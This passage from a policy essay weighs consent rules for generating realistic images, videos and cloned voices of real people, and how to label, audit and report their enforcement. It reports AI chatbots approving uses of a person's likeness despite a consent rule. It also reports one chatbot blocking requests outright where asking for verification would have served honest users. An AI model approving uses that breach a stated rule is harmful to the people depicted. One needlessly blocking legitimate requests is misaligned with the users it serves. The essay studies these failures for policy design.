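| Harm of a false claim | Severe | Depends on the script | Can be severe, and repeatable | Usually mild if edits are limited |
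| Cost to honest users | Consenting adults lose the option | About a minute for each set of terms | A short recording | One click |
| Alternatives | Many and cheap | Fewer of equal quality | Some need only a tick box | Ordinary photo editors |
| Rule | Prohibit | Ask the person | Match spoken consent | Accept a declaration, limit edits, keep logs |

### Sexualised images of real people

The harm of a mistake is severe and a ban requires no face data from anyone, so a general-purpose service should use a content rule here:

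> Do not make or edit a realistic image or video that sexualises an identifiable real person, including yourself. This applies even if the person agrees, and even if the picture you start from is AI-made or edited. "Sexualises" includes removing clothes, replacing them with underwear, swimwear or see-through fabric, and adding a sexual pose.
>
> *Blocked: we filter every request and every result.*

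The wording on AI-made pictures closes a gap that Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, found in four of five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini but not Claude. Ren asked all five to review requests for an image platform and gave them a written rule that using a real person's likeness required that person's authorisation. In 540 runs without a valid licence, they approved none.

In another experiment, Ren supplied an AI-made portrait of the researcher with a note that it was AI-generated, and told the chatbots that no licence existed. The chatbots approved 13 of 30 requests to use it in an advertisement, each time on the grounds that the picture showed no real person. None of the 13 approvals came from Claude. When the picture was a camera photograph with a note about its origin, the chatbots approved none of 30 requests. The tests used one person's face and asked for decisions,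 not images, so they show that the mistake happens but not how common it is.

The ban on self-depiction is the part of the rule most open to dispute. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, points out that bans on sexual content stop sex workers from making images of themselves, which may leave non-consensual images to dominate the market. A critic who gives this concern more weight would let adults depict themselves after a live face check in each session. A specialist adult service could defend this exception if outside testers hardly ever got an impostor past the check. On a general-purpose service, few users would benefit from the exception, and each impostor who passed could make any number of images.

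### A realistic video of a private person

The person shown can vouch for her own consent, and the user can usually reach her even if the provider can't:

> You may make a realistic video of another private adult only after that person approves it. We will give you a link to send them. They will see your picture and script, and can accept, narrow or refuse the request. If they withdraw later, we will make no more videos.
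>
> *Checked: a live camera check matches the person approving to your picture. We compare your prompt with the approved terms before we make the video.*

When consent is missing, a provider can refuse the request or offer a way to obtain consent. When Ren's licence record was missing, or the requester claimed only verbal permission, ChatGPT asked for verification in 23 of 24 runs. The Chinese chatbot Kimi asked in five and blocked the other 19. Both responses prevented the use, but only a request for verification tells an honest user what to do next.

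Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, recommend a similar check for creative works when content is generated. In their design, which they apply to a case study in music, software agents compare each request with conditions that rights holders set. Ren proposes tests that would suit a rule like this one. A tester requests a use outside the agreed scope, then repeats a permitted request after the person has withdrawn consent, and the system passes if it blocks both.

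The rule would also apply to birthday greetings, where the check may be more trouble than it is worth. A provider could exempt greetings and accept a declaration instead if it wrote the scripts itself, because a user couldn't then turn a greeting into a confession. A critic might still object that the formula weighs the user's convenience against harm to someone else, the colleague who never wanted to be imitated. Someone who puts her control first would require her approval for greetings too. The exemption seems reasonable when the script is fixed and the video goes to a private recipient, provided the colleague can have it deleted and block new ones.

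### A cloned voice

A voice clone can read any script, so the speaker should set limits when she consents:

> You may clone a voice only if the speaker reads aloud a new sentence that we generate for your request. It names you and the uses the speaker allows. We will send the speaker a private link for cancelling the clone.
>
> *Checked: we test that the speech is live and matches your voice sample. We filter each script for uses the speaker has not allowed.*

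To send the link, the provider needs the speaker's own email address or phone number.

A critic who doubts that software can recognise synthetic speech would offer voice cloning only to vetted businesses. Outside tests could show whether that restriction is needed. If cheap tools regularly defeat the software, there is little reason to open the service to everyone. Another critic might want the speaker to approve every script, which would suit political endorsements and requests for money but would be impractical for an audiobook narrator. The policy also needs a written exception for people who have lost their voices and can prove their identity in another way.

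### An old family photograph

If the man's family photograph dates from 1950, some of the people in it may be dead and others impossible to identify. A strict consent rule would block almost every restoration, so the provider should limit the harm of a false claim:

> You may restore an old photograph of your family if you have permission to use it and know of no objection from anyone shown or their close relatives. You may repair damage, add colour and add small movements such as a smile. You may not add speech, change clothes or place people in new scenes.
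>
> *Declared: we do not check your statement about permission. Blocked: we filter out the edits listed above. We log your declaration and a fingerprint of the result for one year.*

One year is a compromise between giving relatives time to object and limiting how much data a thief could steal.

Many services already rely on uploaders' declarations. In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined the public pages of 93 systems, including memorials for people and pets and tools for imitating a particular person. They found that 53 relied on the uploader's word and 11 described identity verification. Only 11 had a clear procedure for impersonation complaints or removal, while 52 offered a general report form and 18 showed no route at all. One researcher did the main coding, and some services may have unpublished procedures. Still, giving people better ways to object seems more urgent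 for these services than requiring stricter declarations.

Generated speech needs its own rule because it attributes new words to someone. Shi and DiFranzo describe synthetic videos from 2024 in which the late Chinese celebrity Qiao Renliang greeted his fans. His father said that nobody had consulted the family and that he wanted the video removed.

Relatives may also disagree with one another. Shi and DiFranzo would let affected people ask to have particular material reviewed, corrected or removed, without giving each of them an equal veto. A critic who thinks only the dead person could have consented would ban even an animated smile. That position is consistent, but it would rule out animating nearly every photograph taken before the technology existed. A ban on new speech protects most of what the critic cares about while ruling out fewer animations.

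### Labelling each rule

The four model rules end with labels because a reader can't otherwise tell a checked rule from a declared one. A provider could use four:

| Label | What the provider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Filters out the output whatever the facts | Sexualised images |
| Checked | Obtains evidence from someone other than the user, or examines the user directly | Realistic videos, cloned voices, age |
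| Declared | Takes the user's word | Permission to restore a photograph |
| On complaint | Acts after someone reports a problem | Passing off a labelled video as real |

The "checked" label should name the firm that runs the check. The hosting platform fal tells customers that the developers of the models it offers "may apply their own safeguards". It forbids harmful impersonation that uses someone's voice or likeness without consent, and lists penalties such as suspending accounts and blocking internet addresses. But its policy doesn't state who, if anyone, checks for consent.

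Scholars have long asked for more openness about enforcement. Klyman compared 30 developers' policies and found 127 kinds of prohibited use but little public information on how the developers enforced their policies. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies. All 13 disclosed which uses they allowed and prohibited. The index gives separate points for describing how a company enforces its policy and for publishing enforcement statistics, and only Anthropic met all five criteria on acceptable-use policies.

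Companies can also become less open about how they enforce their policies. Wan and colleagues report that in 2024 OpenAI described its reviewers, automated detectors, warnings and bans. A year later, its document on the same subject gave much less detail.

A company-wide description still doesn't show which rules the company checks. OpenAI came closer to labelling individual rules in its March 2026 announcement about Sora, which distinguished photographs uploaded on the user's word from characters that people controlled themselves. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's machine-readable format for rules about what a model's responses may contain. An organisation can use the same set of rules for training, testing and live monitoring. A version for use conditions would also need to record what evidence the provider requires and who supplies it.

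Linking the written rule to the software matters because a rule on a web page may never reach the model. When Ren asked the five chatbots to write an advertising brief without giving them the consent rule, they wrote it in 12 of 75 runs that lacked valid authorisation. ChatGPT accounted for nine of those 12. With the rule, the chatbots approved none of 75 matching requests, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed.

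Labelling the rules that a provider does not check could help dishonest users find them, but anyone who tries the service can already see where it relies on a tick box. The provider can still keep its filter settings and matching thresholds secret.

Before publishing a policy, the provider should test whether people can apply it. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026) tested Australian universities' written rules on students' use of AI by applying each set of rules to the same cases. Of 300 combinations of rules and cases, 56 (18.7%) had no clear answer, whereas an explicit ban on AI for a task produced the same answer at every university. A provider could ask reviewers to apply its draft policy to a swimsuit edit, a street scene and a satirical speech, then rewrite any rule on which they disagreed. This would test how clear the rules are, but not whether users follow them.

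### What providers should publish

Current enforcement figures mostly count actions, such as bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million banned in the previous six months. The increase could reflect more misuse, more users, better detection or stricter enforcement of Anthropic's rules on supported countries. The report also lists 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 (about 11%) succeeded. This isn't the rate of wrongful bans, because many people never appeal.

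For use conditions, five measures would be more informative:

| Measure | How to obtain it | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| False claims of consent | Random audit | Number sampled, replies and margin of error |
| Legitimate requests refused | Review of a random sample of refusals | Total requests, and people who gave up |
| Impostors who passed | Tests by outside researchers | Number of attempts and methods tried |
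| Time to act on a depicted person's complaint | Time from first report to removal | Median, and time for the slowest tenth |
| Known displacement | Surveys of refused users and independent browsing panels | A range, and the share who could not be followed |

The slowest tenth of complaints matters because the median can look good even when some cases take weeks. Displacement will be the least certain figure because refused users have little reason to tell the provider where they went.

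Outside researchers also need permission to test the checks. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers comprehensively exempted researchers from their policies. A provider could allow approved testers to imitate consenting volunteers, and promise not to ban testers who succeed.

### Auditing 1,000 declarations

Suppose the provider randomly selects 1,000 cases from all those in one month where a user declared that a living person had consented. It asks each user to forward a link to the person shown, who confirms or denies consent after a live face check. An outside auditor should choose the sample so that the provider can't leave out cases that might reflect badly on it.

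If everyone replies and 20 people deny that they consented, the estimated rate of false claims is 2%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.009,

or 0.9 percentage points, giving a range of about 1.1% to 2.9%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for rare events, gives 1.3% to 3.1%. Two audits of this size couldn't reliably distinguish a fall from 2% to 1% from chance.

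People who don't reply create a much larger uncertainty. A user who lied has a good reason not to forward the link, while an honest user's relative may ignore it. If 600 of 1,000 people reply and 12 deny consent, the rate among those who replied is still 2%. But the rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 1.2%, if all 400 missing people consented, to 41.2%, if none did. With 10,000 declarations and the same reply and denial rates, the margin of error among those who replied would shrink, but this range would stay the same.

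It would be better to spend the money on following up. The auditor could choose 100 of the 400 missing cases at random and pursue them by phone, or accept other evidence such as a video message. If 15 of the 100 claims proved false and the other 85 true, the estimate for the whole sample would be

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 15% = 7.2%,

with a margin of about 2.9 points. This is more than three times the rate among those who replied without being chased. If 20 of the 100 cases remained unresolved and only 65 proved true, the estimate could be as high as 15.2%, before allowing for sampling error. The provider should publish that upper figure too.

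The auditor also has to distinguish a refusal from a failed face match. If the live check wrongly rejected 1% of the 980 people who had consented, it would add about ten apparent violations to the 20 real ones. A person should review each failed match before the auditor counts it as a violation. Some mistakes would remain, because a colleague might confirm under pressure or deny having given consent that she now regrets.

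A random sample may also contain too few cases of the most important kind. If 5% of declarations involved videos of co-workers, the audit would include only about 50 of them. At a false-claim rate of 10%, the margin of error for that group would be about eight percentage points. The auditor could sample more of these videos and give each one less weight when calculating the overall rate.

The audit reduces participants' privacy because it involves asking them for face scans to produce a statistic. But only 1,000 people would be asked, rather than everyone, and some of them would learn about videos they would never have discovered. A provider could also base its choice of rule on the results instead of on guesses about *p*.

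### Is an unenforced condition worse than none?

A consent rule that nobody checks may mislead customers, regulators and the colleague into thinking she has some protection. Klyman suggests that some companies may publish policies as public relations, since a policy costs nothing if they don't invest in enforcing it. Policies also move responsibility from the company to its users. Google had told researchers by 2024 that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

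But Klyman also argues that an unenforced policy can encourage responsible use, because most users are not bad actors. Businesses have legal reasons to comply too. A specific declaration can make a careless user realise he needs to ask, and can count against him later if he lied. Deleting the rule would lose these benefits without protecting anyone.

The objection is strongest when a provider uses a declaration to justify allowing something it could block. A tick box for sexualised images of real people would be worse than a ban, even if the provider labelled it honestly. For lower-risk uses, the "declared" label removes much of the deception. The colleague won't see that label if she never reads the policy, so the provider should repeat it on the complaint page. The provider should also never describe a video as "consent verified" when the user has only declared consent.

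### Do strict checks only restrain careful companies?

A strict policy binds only the company that adopts it. Its honest customers do extra work to comply, while determined users switch to a nudification site or an open-weight model. In the earlier example, a provider with 30% of the market stopped 80% of forbidden videos on its own service but reduced the total by only 12%.

Users' ability to switch to other services is a good reason to avoid expensive checks where substitutes are plentiful and the harm is small, but it does little to justify dropping the ban on sexualised images, which doesn't burden most users and still stops impulsive ones. A check on realistic video is easier to justify while few other services match the quality, so the provider should set a date for reviewing that rule and publish what it has learned about users switching.

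Careful companies can also make it easier for others to adopt the same rules. Klyman found large differences between policies and recommends that developers seek agreement on acceptable use and make their rules compatible where appropriate. If several providers accepted the same signed consent terms, a colleague could approve a video without learning a new system for each provider, and a small company wouldn't have to build its own. Companies that want to attract careless users would still refuse to adopt the shared terms.
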